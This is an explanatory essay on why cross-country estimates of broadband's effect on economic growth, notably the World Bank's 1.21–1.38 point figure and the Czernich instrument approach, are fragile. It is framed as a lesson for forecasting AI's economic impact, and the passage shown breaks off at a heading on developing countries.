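# What the Fragile Broadband Growth Estimates Teach About Forecasting AI's Economic Impact

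## What the broadband estimates measured, and the terms needed to read them

Since the early 2000s economists have tried to estimate how much broadband, meaning fast and permanently connected internet access, adds to economic growth. The best-known answer, which circulated around 2010, was that ten more subscriptions per 100 people raise growth by about 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points a year. That would lift a rich economy's growth from 2% a year to more than 3%. In September 2010 the Broadband Commission (2010), an advocacy body backed by two UN agencies, with the heads of Cisco and Ericsson among its members, put the claim to world leaders on the eve of a UN summit. Kenny (2011), in *Overselling Broadband*, traced the Commission's figure to a World Bank study of about 120 countries.

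The World Bank estimate was for a rise of ten percentage points in broadband penetration (subscriptions per 100 people), but the Commission wrote of a "10 per cent increase in broadband penetration". A country that goes from 5 subscriptions per 100 people to 5.5 has raised its penetration by 10 per cent. To raise it by ten percentage points, it would have to reach 15, a change twenty times as large.

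Forecasters now face much the same task with artificial intelligence as they did with broadband. They have to estimate how much a new, fast-spreading technology will add to output before there is much data, and governments will plan around whichever estimate becomes widely used. The broadband estimates did become widely used, and other researchers have since had more than fifteen years to test them. Unlike those estimates, most AI forecasts do not come from comparisons between countries, so they do not necessarily share the same faults. To see which faults they do share, one has to know what the broadband estimates measured.

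### What broadband was and how fast it spread

Minges (2015), in *Exploring the Relationship between Broadband and Economic Growth*, dates the start of broadband to the late 1990s, when firms in some rich countries began to sell fast connections over ordinary telephone wires and television cables. The usual statistical threshold is a download speed of 256 kilobits per second. Paltridge (2001), in *The Development of Broadband Access in the OECD Countries*, chose that speed because it was the slowest service that telephone companies sold as broadband. The international series from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN's telecoms agency), republished by Our World in Data (2026), uses the same threshold. It covers homes and organisations, leaves out mobile networks, and runs from 1998. A 256-kilobit line counts the same in this series as a fibre line several thousand times faster.

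Penetration never comes near 100 because a household or an office usually shares one line. ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025) reports 39 fixed-broadband subscriptions per 100 people in high-income countries, 20 worldwide and 0.6 in low-income countries. An increase of ten subscriptions per 100 people is therefore large, about a quarter of the total increase in high-income countries since broadband was introduced.

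Broadband spread quickly in rich countries. Paltridge counted 3.1 million subscribers at the end of 1999 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and just under 22 million by June 2001. The average OECD country still had only one subscriber per 100 people at the start of 2001, while Korea had passed 11 by March. ITU's *Birth of Broadband* (2003) put the world total at about 63 million at the start of 2003, up 72% in a year. Denmark went from 8.3 per 100 people in 2002 to 31.9 in 2006, according to Statistics Finland's *Broadband access in OECD countries per 100 inhabitants in 2001-2006* (2007). Broadband was still rare in poor countries in 2008, when those with incomes below $10,000 a head averaged 1.3 subscriptions per 100 people in Kenny's data, against 16 in countries above that line.

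Economists compared many countries because the record for any one country was too short to show much. Minges cites a rule of thumb that a simple regression needs at least 30 observations, plus ten for each additional variable. Only ten countries had any data in 1998, and even those would have had just 16 yearly observations by 2013.

They also had a theoretical reason to expect a large effect. A general-purpose technology is one of the few inventions, like steam power or electricity, that change how work is done across the whole economy and prompt further inventions. van Welsum (2008), in *Broadband and the Economy*, a report for the OECD, described information technology as a general-purpose technology and broadband as its enabling infrastructure, much like the grid for electricity. This creates a measurement problem, which van Welsum acknowledged, because broadband's effect cannot be separated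 from that of computers, just as the grid's cannot be separated from that of electric motors.

Productivity gains from general-purpose technologies also tend to come late. Economists look for these gains in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital used. If a country's output rises by 3%, and extra workers and machines account for 2 points of that, TFP has risen by about 1%. TFP can even fall at first while firms reorganise. Electricity made its main contribution to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. By historical standards, a large effect from broadband within its first decade would have been surprising. Van Welsum thought that broadband and computers might have faster, and perhaps stronger, effects than earlier technologies, but conceded that very few studies had examined broadband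 directly.

### A growth regression with five countries

A growth regression is a statistical model that explains differences in countries' growth rates by their characteristics. The five countries below are invented.

| Country | Broadband subscriptions per 100 people | Growth of GDP per head, % a year | Adults who finished secondary school, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.2 | 30 |
| B | 5 | 1.2 | 30 |
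| C | 10 | 2.2 | 50 |
| D | 15 | 3.2 | 70 |
| E | 20 | 3.2 | 70 |

Leave the schooling column aside for the moment. Plot growth against penetration and draw the straight line that passes closest to the five points, in the sense that the squared vertical distances add up to as little as possible. The line is:

growth = 1.0 + 0.12 × penetration

The coefficient of 0.12 means that, among these countries, one more subscription per 100 people goes with 0.12 percentage points more growth a year, and ten more go with 1.2 points. The broadband claim used almost exactly the same figure, but for what would happen to one country if it laid more cable. The coefficient describes a difference between countries.

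Now bring in schooling. A and B have the same schooling and the same growth, although B has broadband and A has none. D and E match each other in the same way. Put both variables into the regression and the best fit becomes:

growth = −0.3 + 0.05 × schooling + 0 × penetration

The broadband coefficient has fallen from 0.12 to zero. In this invented world, schooling raises growth and better-educated people buy more broadband, but broadband has no effect on growth. Real demand is somewhat similar. Koutroumpis's *The economic impact of broadband* models a country's broadband uptake as depending on its income, education, research spending and urbanisation as well as on price, and most of those could plausibly affect growth other than through broadband. When economists add a variable like schooling to the regression, they call it a control. They can add only the controls they have thought of and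 can measure.

The table would look the same if schooling were irrelevant and fast-growing countries simply became rich enough to buy more connections. This is reverse causality, in which the outcome drives the supposed cause. With the regression reversed, each extra point of growth goes with 7.5 more subscriptions per 100 people. Each regression explains 90% of the variation in the variable it predicts, so the fit doesn't show which way the influence runs.

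Minges did the same with real countries, using data for 2012. Ten more subscriptions per 100 people went with $13,036 more GDP per head, and when the variables were swapped, $1,000 more income per head went with 0.4 more subscriptions per 100 people. Both models explained 55% of the variation. Minges thought that the influence probably runs in both directions and that econometric models "cannot prove causation". Hamadoun Touré, then head of the ITU, was less careful in public. He said that improvements in penetration "directly correlate" with improvements in GDP, and concluded that more and cheaper broadband is better for a country's growth.

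Both problems are forms of endogeneity. A supposed cause is endogenous when the outcome affects it, or when something else affects them both.

### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-off rise in the size of the economy, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate, which compounds. If an economy of size 100 would otherwise stand still, a level effect of 1% raises it to 101, where it stays. A growth effect of 1 point a year also raises it to 101 after one year, so the two can't be told apart at that stage, but the economy then reaches about 110.5 after ten years and 122 after twenty.

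People repeated the broadband claim as a growth effect, meaning that more subscriptions would make an economy grow faster every year. Kenny shows the problem with taking such a claim literally, using an earlier paper on mobile phones by Leonard Waverman and colleagues. That paper estimated that ten more mobile subscriptions per 100 people add 0.6 points to growth in developing countries. Argentina went from about 1 subscription per 100 people in 1995 to 117. By that estimate, it should have been growing some seven points a year faster than before, but its total growth rate had averaged about 2.4% over the preceding twenty years. Kenny's explanation was that the paper's method for dealing with reverse causality had failed. If the estimate was never meant for a country with more phones than people, which is a fair defense, then nobody should use it as a general multiplier.

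In Koutroumpis's model, broadband adoption raises the level of GDP. An increase from 20 to 30 lines per 100 people adds the same total amount whether it takes five years or ten, and the gains from adoption stop once everybody who wants a line has one. For the OECD countries, where penetration rose from 3.8 to 31.3 lines per 100 people between 2002 and 2016, Koutroumpis reports a total gain of 4.34%, or about 0.3% a year. The published calculation appears to use base-10 logarithms in a formula that needs natural ones. With natural logarithms, the same coefficient gives about 10% in total, or 0.7% a year. Even the higher figure is far below the popular claim, under which the 27.5-point rise would have added more than 3 percentage points to growth in every later year.

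Many published numbers mix these quantities. The Broadband Commission's fact sheet *Economic Growth* puts estimates from 0.24% to 1.50% on a single scale, as the gain from a 10% rise in penetration. Part of that sixfold spread comes from differences in units. Minges points out that some researchers estimate the effect on GDP and others on its growth rate, some use totals and others figures per head, and a few relate growth to the *growth* of penetration, which is a different variable.

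### Instruments and fixed effects

Economists have two standard tools against endogeneity, and the better broadband papers use one or both.

An instrument is a variable that shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. Imagine a government chose by lottery which towns got broadband first. Winning raises a town's penetration and affects its growth in no other way, so if the winners later grow faster, broadband must be the reason. The lottery would fail as an instrument if officials had secretly favoured towns where a factory was about to open, because winning would then be linked to growth for another reason. Countries do not hold such lotteries, so researchers have to find a substitute in history or geography. *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (Czernich, Falck and colleagues, 2009) uses older telephone and cable-television networks. It first predicts each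 country's penetration from these networks, then relates growth to predicted rather than actual penetration. The data cannot settle whether the networks affect growth only through broadband, so that assumption has to be defended by argument.

Fixed effects control for everything that stays constant about a country, or everything common to all countries in a given year. They require a panel, a dataset that follows several countries over several years. With country fixed effects, the regression compares Denmark in years when it had more broadband with Denmark in years when it had less, rather than with Turkey. Climate, legal tradition and anything else that stayed the same drops out of the comparison.

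Year fixed effects do the same for shared shocks. In Minges's figures, world growth fell from about 4% in 2007 to −2.1% in 2009 while broadband kept spreading, so a regression over that period without year effects would tend to make broadband look harmful. Neither kind of fixed effect accounts for other changes within a country that coincide with changes in broadband, such as a school reform or a housing boom. They also don't remove reverse causality, since a country may buy more connections during a few good years.

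### The record of growth regressions

Broadband researchers adopted a method with a reputation for unstable estimates. The five invented countries show why. Dropping A and E raises the coefficient on broadband from 0.12 to 0.20, and keeping only A and B reduces it to zero. Real samples are larger, but they rarely exceed 150 or so countries, and there are nearly as many factors that might influence growth.

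Ross Levine and David Renelt showed this systematically in 1992 by re-running growth regressions with many different combinations of controls. Most of the variables that economists had linked to growth lost their statistical significance or changed sign under some combination. The share of GDP that a country invests was one of the few that held up. Xavier Sala-i-Martin thought the test too strict, since a variable could fail because of a single combination. In 1997 he used a milder test, and a fair number of variables passed. The milder test still does not solve the endogeneity problem, because a correlation can hold under every set of controls even when growth causes the variable rather than the other way around.

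The World Bank broadband study followed a framework that Robert Barro published in 1991. Minges notes the irony that Barro himself later doubted how precisely such regressions can identify the variables that matter. Kenny went further, writing that few if any results on the causes of growth are robust, and that the causes seem to vary a good deal with time and place. If so, broadband could bring large gains in one country and very small ones in another, and a finance minister could not tell from an average over 120 countries which to expect.

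## The World Bank's 2009 regression: timing, range and implied growth

That average comes from a single equation in *Economic Impacts of Broadband*, a chapter by Christine Qiang and Carlo Rossotto, with Kaoru Kimura, in a 2009 World Bank report. They had little to build on, because the country-level studies of 2001 to 2003 were projections made when few people had a connection. One of those studies valued universal broadband in the United States at $300 billion to $500 billion of GDP by 2006. Qiang and her co-authors wanted an estimate based on observed growth in both poor and rich countries.

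### The equation and its margin of error

With their estimates filled in, the equation is:

growth = −1.73 − 0.100 × income in 1980 + 0.164 × investment + 0.001 × schooling + 0.121 × broadband (high-income countries) + 0.138 × broadband (all other countries) − 1.02 (Sub-Saharan Africa only) − 0.66 (Latin America and the Caribbean only) + error

Growth is the average yearly growth of GDP per head between 1980 and 2006, in per cent. Income is GDP per head in 1980, evidently in thousands of dollars, although no unit is given. Its minus sign means that countries that started richer grew more slowly, by about one percentage point a year for each extra $10,000. Investment is the average share of GDP invested over the period, and an extra ten percentage points go with 1.6 points more growth. Schooling is primary enrolment in 1980, a stand-in for the skills of the workforce, and it has no measurable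 effect. The two regional terms lower the prediction only for countries in those regions. The error is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The regression uses average broadband penetration between 1980 and 2006, with one coefficient for high-income countries and another for the rest. Multiplying these coefficients by ten gives the 1.21 and 1.38 points of growth that people quoted. The Broadband Commission's 1.3 is about halfway between them.

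Both estimates are imprecise. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance alone might move the estimate. The coefficient for high-income countries is 0.121 and its t-statistic is 2.87, so its standard error is 0.121 ÷ 2.87, or 0.042. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the range is roughly 0.4 to 2.0 points of growth per ten subscriptions. For the other countries, the estimate is 1.38 points with a t-statistic of 1.96, and the range is from about zero to 2.8. The apparent extra gain of 0.17 points for poorer countries is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

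These intervals allow only for chance. They assume that the equation is otherwise right, and in particular that broadband caused the growth.

### Growth that came before the technology

Data on broadband begin in 1998. For eighteen of the twenty-six years of growth in the equation, there was no broadband to speak of.

If broadband did cause the growth, the estimate implies that it made a rich country with an average of ten subscriptions per 100 people grow 1.21 points a year faster over the whole period. Broadband can't have raised growth in 1985, so all the extra growth must have come in the last eight years. Spreading 26 years of extra growth over eight gives 1.21 × 26 ÷ 8, or about 3.9 points a year, for economies whose growth averaged 2.1%. By 2006 such a country would have been about 36% richer than an identical one without broadband. Yet at the start of 2001 the average OECD country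 had only one subscriber per 100 people.

The meaning of "an average of ten" is also unclear, because the authors do not explain how they treated the years before 1998. If they counted those years as zeros, a country would have needed an average of 30 subscriptions per 100 people from 1998 to 2006 to reach ten, and none had that. If they averaged only the years with data, the variable measures penetration at the end of the period. Kenny, who also audited the other studies the Commission cited, takes it to reflect penetration in about 2004 or 2005.

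His explanation is that countries that grew faster after 1980 could afford to build broadband faster in 2004. The equation makes this a bigger problem because it holds income in 1980 constant, and so compares countries that started equally rich. Among those, the countries that grew faster were necessarily richer in 2005, and richer countries buy more connections.

An example shows how large the resulting error could be. Two countries start in 1980 with incomes of $10,000 per person, and broadband has no effect on their growth. One grows at 1% a year and the other at 3%, so by 2006 their incomes are about $13,000 and $21,600. In the cross-country data that Minges plotted, $1,000 more income goes with 0.4 more subscriptions per 100 people, so the faster-growing country should have about 3.4 more. A regression on the two countries would give a coefficient of about 0.6 (2 percentage points of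 growth divided by 3.4 subscriptions), nearly five times the published 0.121. In real data, penetration varies for many other reasons, which would lower the coefficient, but income alone could still account for the published one.

Kenny also corrected the timing by comparing broadband penetration with later growth. He compared penetration in 2001 with growth from 2001 to 2006 in 129 countries, then penetration in 2003 with growth from 2003 to 2008 in 134. Both times he found a weak negative relationship.

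This check is useful but crude. He reports it in a footnote and mentions no controls, so he was not repeating the World Bank's equation with better dates. Poor countries had almost no broadband and many were growing quickly in those years, which would produce a negative relationship even if broadband did some good. There was also little broadband to compare in 2001, when the richer countries in his data averaged 1.8 subscriptions per 100 people and the poorer ones practically none. The check does show that the positive relationship is not visible in the raw data when growth is measured after broadband.

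### Ten more subscriptions in countries that had three

The ten-point step is a convenient round number, but for poor countries it is far outside anything in the data. The World Bank study puts penetration in 2006 at 3.4 per 100 people in low-income countries and 3.8 in middle-income ones, against 18.6 in developed economies. The first two figures look too high, because other estimates are lower even though they are for later years. The ITU series that Minges uses has 2.3 for all developing countries in 2007, and Kenny's average for countries below $10,000 per head was 1.3 in 2008.

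If nearly all the poorer countries had between zero and four broadband subscribers per 100 people, the data give almost no information about what happens between four and fourteen, and any claim about that range assumes that the regression line stays straight. The few countries with more broadband than their neighbours also strongly influence the line's slope, and they were likely doing well for other reasons.

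A more modest claim, within the range of the data, would have been that going from no broadband to the middle-income average of 3.8 subscriptions per 100 people is associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, with an interval from zero to one point. Developing countries averaged only 6.6 subscriptions per 100 people in 2014, eight years after the study's data ended. The Commission's advice to their governments relied on a larger increase in subscriptions than these countries had yet seen.

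### Four technologies in the same equation

Qiang and her co-authors ran the equation four times, each time with a different technology as the broadband term. The table gives the extra percentage points of yearly growth associated with ten more lines, subscriptions or users per 100 people, with t-statistics in brackets.

| Technology | High-income countries | Other countries | Share of variation in growth explained |
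|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44% |
| Fixed telephone lines | 0.43 (4.11) | 0.73 (3.18) | 52% |
| Mobile phones | 0.60 (4.03) | 0.81 (3.54) | 52% |
| Internet users | 0.77 (3.69) | 1.12 (2.91) | 51% |
| Broadband | 1.21 (2.87) | 1.38 (1.96) | 49% |

The coefficients rise from each technology to the next, and the authors concluded that broadband seems to have the largest effect on growth. But broadband has the lowest t-statistics of the four, and the equation explains the least variation in growth when it includes broadband. By those measures, fixed lines and mobile phones both predict growth better than broadband.

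The four estimates must overlap a great deal, because their sum far exceeds the growth rich countries had. In Kenny's data for 2001, the average rich country had about 42 fixed lines, 53 mobile subscriptions, 25 internet users and 1.8 broadband subscriptions per 100 people. Multiplying each by its high-income coefficient gives 1.8, 3.2, 1.9 and 0.2 points of growth, or about seven points a year, but developed economies grew at 2.1%. The simplest explanation is that each technology is partly a proxy for the same lasting trait of countries that do well.

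A study of mobile phones by Waverman, Meschi and Fuss (2005) provides direct evidence of such a trait. The study, published in the Vodafone policy paper *Africa: The Impact of Mobile Phones* and partly funded by Vodafone, found a correlation of 0.81 between the number of fixed lines countries had in 1960–79 and the number of mobile phones they had in 1996–2003. In a note, Waverman, Meschi and Fuss conceded that a third factor, such as the quality of a country's institutions, might drive both growth and mobile phones, and that they had not yet tested for it.

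Differences of scale probably explain some of the rise in the coefficients, but it isn't possible to say how much. If all four technologies stood for the same trait, a scarcer one would need a larger coefficient per subscription to account for the same difference in growth. That fits the order of the table, which is roughly the order in which the technologies spread, with the newest having the lowest average over the period. But if scale were the whole explanation, the four products worked out above should be about equal, and they run from 0.2 to 3.2. With Kenny's figures for 2008 they are 1.5, 6.9, 3.9 and 1.9. Neither year matches the variable in the equation, an unpublished average over 1980–2006, so the products are only a rough test.

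### What the coefficients imply for actual economies

Kenny's Argentine example is also relevant to broadband because the World Bank study used nearly the same method as Waverman and colleagues, whose work it cites as a model. Waverman and colleagues related average growth in 92 countries from 1980 to 2003 to average mobile penetration from 1996 to 2003. In poorer countries, ten more mobile phones per 100 people were associated with 0.59 percentage points more growth a year.

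Argentina averaged 11.4 phones per 100 people in those years. By the estimate, phones were adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to its growth, yet growth per head averaged −0.3%. That is awkward for the estimate but possible, since Argentina had plenty of other troubles. Kenny's figure of seven extra points applies only to a later period, once phones had spread to everybody. An economy that gained seven points every year would be nearly twice as large after ten years as it would otherwise have been.

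Kenny was extending the line beyond the data, since no poorer country in the sample had averaged more than 67 phones per 100 people. But the authors had used the line for prediction themselves, writing that the Philippines, with 27 phones per 100 people, might have long-run growth up to one point higher than Indonesia, with 9, if the gap in phones lasted.

Waverman and colleagues had already rejected an earlier model of their own because its results were implausible. In that model, which used yearly data for 38 developing countries, doubling mobile penetration raised output by 10%. Penetration was more than doubling every two years while these economies grew at about 2% a year, so phones would have accounted for all of their growth. The researchers judged this too high and switched to long averages, which gave what they called more sensible results, and those results did look sensible while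 phones were scarce.

Phones could have mattered a great deal without adding seven points a year to growth. In the Center for Global Development's *The Internet and Development Two Decades Later*, Kenny admitted he had been badly wrong in 2002, when he called the internet an unsuitable technology for poor people. He had not foreseen cheap mobile access or mobile banking, and he now thinks mobile communications have had a large enough impact to upend the GDP statistics of several developing countries.

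The developed world had 28.3 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people in 2014. Multiplying that by the regression's coefficient of 0.121 gives 3.4 extra points of growth a year. Added to the average of 2.1% for 1980–2006, when there was hardly any broadband, that implies growth of about 5.5% per person. The developed world grew far more slowly. The whole world economy, which includes faster-growing poor countries, grew 2.4% in 2012 in Minges's figures, and 4.3% in its best year since 2000. Even the bottom of the 95% interval implies 1.1 extra points a year, which would raise the 1980–2006 average by about half.

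If something else offset the growth boost that the regression implies, rich economies without broadband would have been shrinking by at least 1.3% a year, in peacetime, for reasons nobody has identified. High-income countries have since reached 39 broadband subscriptions per 100 people, which implies a boost of 4.7 percentage points a year.

In France, broadband penetration rose by 11.5 points from the start of the financial crisis in 2008. By the World Bank's estimate, that should have added about 1.4 points to annual growth, but income per head fell. The crisis explains much of the fall, which is a fair defence of the estimate. Minges also points out that French households and firms kept buying broadband while incomes were falling, so rising income cannot be the only reason it spreads. Kenny's reading of the World Bank result explains a lot of the correlation, though probably not all of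 it.

### The authors' defence

The World Bank chapter acknowledged several of these problems. It described itself as a first attempt, and said that penetration rates were potentially endogenous and that its growth model "does not deal with this problem explicitly". It also noted that the coefficient for poorer countries was significant only at the 10% level, and suggested that broadband there was too new to have reached a critical mass. It recommended that future work split the years into shorter periods to see whether broadband or growth came first. Its conclusion still called the benefits "major and robust" for both developed and developing countries.

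Their main argument against reverse causality was a Hausman test, which compares an ordinary regression estimate with one that uses an instrument. A difference too large to be due to chance suggests that the ordinary estimate is biased. They used the initial penetration of each technology as instruments, found no significant difference, and kept the ordinary estimates.

Initial penetration is a poor instrument for broadband. The first figures date from 1998 at the earliest, when only ten countries had broadband, and two thirds of the growth in the equation had already happened by then. Countries that had prospered since 1980 were likely to get broadband sooner and start with more lines. Initial penetration therefore shares the fault of the variable it replaces, and the two estimates will tend to agree because they are biased in the same way.

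The test can also find no sign of endogeneity simply because the instrumented estimate is too imprecise to reveal a difference. The World Bank published no figures for its test, but Waverman and colleagues did for their equivalent test on mobile phones, which used the fixed lines of 1960–79 as the instrument. Across all their countries, ten more phones went with 0.39 points of growth in the ordinary regression. The instrumented estimate was almost the same, 0.37, but its standard error was nearly three times as large, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.1. The test found no sign of a difference between the two estimates (p = 0.997), and Waverman and colleagues concluded that endogeneity was unlikely to be an issue.

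With standard errors of that size, the test would have detected a problem only if the two estimates differed by at least about 0.7 points. If phones had no effect on growth and the instrument were perfect, the expected difference would have been only about 0.4 points. The test would therefore usually have missed the problem even if the ordinary estimate came entirely from reverse causality.

The best evidence for the World Bank's 2009 estimates is a 2012 replication by Scott, reported by Minges, which ran the same model on 86 countries with growth from 1980 to 2011. Ten more broadband subscriptions per 100 people were associated with 1.19 percentage points more growth in developed countries and 1.35 in developing ones, compared with 1.21 and 1.38 in the original study. The original figures therefore did not depend on the particular countries or the final year. But Scott also averaged growth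 over the whole period from 1980, although broadband only arrived in the late 1990s. If earlier growth led to more broadband, that would have affected the new results too.

The other technologies held up less well in the re-run. The coefficient for mobile phones fell from 0.60 to 0.21 in developed countries and from 0.81 to 0.40 in developing ones. It is hard to see why five more years of data would cut a phone's contribution to growth by half or more. The coefficient would shrink this way if phones were a marker of wealth, since they stop separating rich countries from poor ones once everybody has one. In Kenny's data, rich countries had nine times as many mobile subscriptions per head as poor ones in 2001 and about twice as many in 2008. For broadband, they still had about twelve times as many in 2008.

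Rerunning this regression could not have revealed the missing 3.4 points either. The regression compares countries, and its constant term absorbs any change that affects them all equally. If growth had fallen by two points in every country after 2008, the constant would have fallen by two points and the broadband coefficient would not have changed.

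## Reverse causality and the two main attempts to remove it

The World Bank's Hausman test was unlikely to detect reverse causality and could not remove it. Economists have tried to remove it in two main ways. Nina Czernich, Oliver Falck, Tobias Kretschmer and Ludger Woessmann predicted each country's broadband adoption from the telephone and cable-television networks that predated it, then related growth to the predicted levels. Lars-Hendrik Röller and Leonard Waverman built a model for telephones that estimates demand, supply and GDP together, and Pantelis Koutroumpis adapted it to broadband. Both approaches gave positive effects, but they depend on assumptions that economists can't fully check with the data.

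### Predicting broadband from older networks

Czernich and her co-authors studied 25 OECD countries from 1996 to 2007. They published in late 2009, when governments were including broadband in their stimulus packages. *Breitbandinfrastruktur und wissensbasiertes volkswirtschaftliches Wachstum* (Czernich, Falck and colleagues, 2009), a summary for German readers, lists planned broadband spending from $2.66 per person in Germany to $1,589 in Australia. In it, they thank Deutsche Telekom for financing the research.

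Early broadband used existing telephone and television cables, and firms laying fibre usually run it through existing ducts, so a country with many telephone lines and cable connections could connect more people at a reasonable cost. The researchers therefore predicted broadband from the size of both networks in 1996, the year before Canada became the first country to have it. Growth after 1996 cannot have changed the size of a network in 1996, so predicting broadband this way removes the simplest form of reverse causality.

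To turn old networks into a prediction for each year, they used the S-shaped curve along which many technologies spread, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. Its formula is:

B(t) = γ ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (t − τ)))

B(t) is broadband subscriptions per 100 people in year t. γ is the ceiling, which penetration approaches but never passes. β sets the speed, and τ is the turning point, the year in which penetration reaches half the ceiling and is rising fastest. The old networks set the ceiling:

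γ = γ₀ + γ₁ × telephone lines per 100 people + γ₂ × cable connections per 100 people

Jahangard and Pourahmadi (2013), in *The Effects of Broadband Infrastructure on Economic Growth in Developing Countries*, applied the same method to 46 developing countries, and their published coefficients show how it works. They used only telephone lines, because many of these countries had no cable television or no data on it. Their estimates were −0.48 for γ₀, 0.42 for γ₁, 0.79 for β and early 2007 for τ. For two countries that had 10 and 20 telephone lines per 100 people in 1999, the curve gives these predictions:

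| Telephone lines per 100 people, 1999 | Broadband ceiling | Predicted broadband, 2004 | Predicted broadband, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Nothing else about a country enters the prediction, so a property boom or a telecoms reform may change how many people buy broadband without changing these figures. The second country's prediction is 2.1 times the first's in every year because the speed and turning point are the same for all countries.

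The predicted figure then replaces actual penetration in a growth regression. According to Minges, this regression explains annual growth in GDP per head using penetration, changes in investment, schooling and the working-age population, income before broadband arrived, and the number of years since it arrived.

In this equation, the *level* of penetration explains the *rate* of growth, so a country that reaches 20 subscriptions per 100 people and stays there gets the same boost to growth every year. Czernich and colleagues assumed this because, in theory, broadband spreads ideas and so should speed up technical progress. If only new connections added to growth, the equation would need to use the yearly change in penetration instead.

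### A yearly gain and an income gap

Minges reports that ten more subscriptions per 100 people were associated with 0.65 percentage points more growth a year when the equation used actual broadband penetration. The figure was 0.9 to 1.5 points when it used predicted penetration. The lower estimate comes from 20 countries, with controls for capital, schooling and labour, and the upper from all 25 countries without those controls. Czernich and colleagues reported the same range in the 2011 journal version of the paper.

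They illustrated the result with Germany. If it had raised its penetration by ten percentage points in 2003, roughly its distance from the leading countries, its GDP per head in 2007 would have been 3.7% to 5.9% higher. That gain compounds over four years, so they did mean a growth effect.

A separate regression compared income before and after broadband arrived, with country and year fixed effects. GDP per head was on average 2.7% to 3.9% higher in the years after introduction. Minges reports this as GDP per head *growing* 2.7% to 3.9% more, which is a far larger claim. That would mean introducing broadband more than doubled the growth rate of a rich economy growing at 2% a year.

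The income gap is roughly consistent with the yearly gain, but it isn't evidence that the gain recurs every year. If a country went steadily from no broadband to 20 subscriptions per 100 people over seven years, and each ten subscriptions added 1.2 percentage points to annual growth, its income would end up about 8.4% higher than it would have been without broadband. The gap would average 2.8% over the seven years. A one-off gain of about 3% soon after broadband's introduction would produce about the same average.

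Like the World Bank's estimate, the yearly figure is implausibly large. Developed economies had 18.6 subscriptions per 100 people in 2006. At 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points of growth for every ten subscriptions per 100 people, broadband would have added 1.7 to 2.8 points a year, which is most or all of the growth those economies had averaged since 1980.

### Other ways old networks could affect growth

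An instrument has to affect growth only through broadband, but telephone networks in the 1990s were not randomly distributed across countries. In 1990, Switzerland had 58 lines per 100 people and a GDP per head of $27,831, while Portugal had 24 lines and $4,378. *Telecommunications Infrastructure and Economic Development* (Röller and Waverman, 2000) reports these figures and finds that telephone lines alone account for about 65% of the variation in income per head among OECD countries that year. Countries with more telephone lines could therefore have grown at different rates because of other differences between rich and poorer countries, such as their institutions or mix of industries.

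A more direct objection is that the old telephone networks may have affected growth other than through broadband. Röller and Waverman concluded that telephone networks themselves raise output, and by more once a country has over 40 lines per 100 people, a level the average OECD country had passed by 1990. Czernich and colleagues cite that study as a good example of how to identify a cause in macroeconomic data, but they argue that the direct effect of the old networks shrank once people could use mobile phones and internet calls instead.

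They also tested whether the 1996 networks predicted the spread of mobile phones and computers, and found that they did not. This check is useful because a network that predicted every modern technology would be little more than a marker of prosperity, and the estimate would credit broadband with the effects of all of them. Waverman's later study of mobile phones found a close correlation between old fixed lines and later mobile use, but it covered poor countries as well as rich ones. The spread of mobile phones varied less among the 25 mostly rich countries in the broadband sample, so the old networks had less variation to predict. The check also covers only two rival explanations, and leaves out institutions and industrial structure.

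### How much depends on the shape of the curve

Czernich and colleagues added the 1996 networks to the growth equation as controls, and the broadband estimate held. They could do this because their predicted penetration is a ceiling set by those networks, multiplied by a curve that changes over time. The controls remove any constant advantage of well-wired countries. The estimate also held with country and year fixed effects.

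After that, only timing is left. The broadband coefficient is positive if growth in well-wired countries improved, relative to growth in the others, as the S-curve rose between 1996 and 2007. Anything else that favoured those countries more in 2005 than in 1998 would also raise the coefficient, and anything that favoured them less would lower it. The authors say the telephone network's direct effect was shrinking, which would lower the estimate because well-wired countries would have been losing an advantage while broadband spread. Other changes could raise it, and the controls would not remove either kind.

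The S-curve also matters because its prediction errors can distort the growth estimate if it has the wrong shape. Errors from a straight-line prediction are by construction uncorrelated with the prediction, even if the true relationship is curved, but a fitted curve doesn't guarantee this. Czernich and colleagues warn that the right functional form is decisive, and they defend theirs by citing the many studies that have found S-shaped diffusion since Zvi Griliches described it for hybrid corn in 1957.

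There is good evidence that broadband adoption follows an S-shaped curve, but the method also assumes that the curve has the same speed and turning point in every country. Korea was already far ahead of the average OECD country in early 2001, and a common curve can fit that lead only by giving Korea a very high ceiling. The ceilings are also extrapolations, because the data stop in 2007 and penetration in the OECD kept rising long afterwards.

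### Why the corrected estimate is larger

Correcting for reverse causality raised the estimate from 0.65 to between 0.9 and 1.5. The correction ought to have lowered it, because reverse causality should inflate the uncorrected figure.

One possible reason is that the bias is downward in this dataset. The World Bank averaged growth over 26 years, but Czernich and colleagues used yearly growth. In a given year, the countries with the most broadband are already rich, and rich countries tend to grow more slowly. The yearly regression controls for income before broadband, which should remove much of this bias. Governments may also subsidise broadband most when their economies are weak, so that connections increase while growth falls. Czernich and colleagues list such interventions among the obstacles to a causal estimate.

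The plain estimate would also be too low if penetration is a noisy measure of the broadband that matters for growth, because noise shrinks the regression coefficient towards zero. A good instrument would correct this. To turn a true effect of 0.9 into 0.65, noise would have to make up 28% of the variation in penetration that is left after the controls. For a true effect of 1.5, the share would have to be 57%. That seems like a lot for a count of subscriptions, although the count treats slow and fast lines as the same.

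A flaw in the instrument is the most worrying possibility, because the method magnifies it. In Jahangard and Pourahmadi's curve, ten more telephone lines per 100 people are associated with 2.8 more broadband subscriptions in 2008. If the better-wired country also grows 0.1 points a year faster for an unrelated reason, the method attributes that growth to the 2.8 subscriptions. This adds about 0.35 points to the estimated effect of ten more subscriptions, enough to explain the whole gap between 0.65 and 0.9.

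These explanations could all be partly true, and the published results don't separate them. Anyone who doubts the instrument has no reason to prefer the estimates of 0.9 to 1.5 over the plain estimate of 0.65, which may still be biased by reverse causality.

### The same method in developing countries

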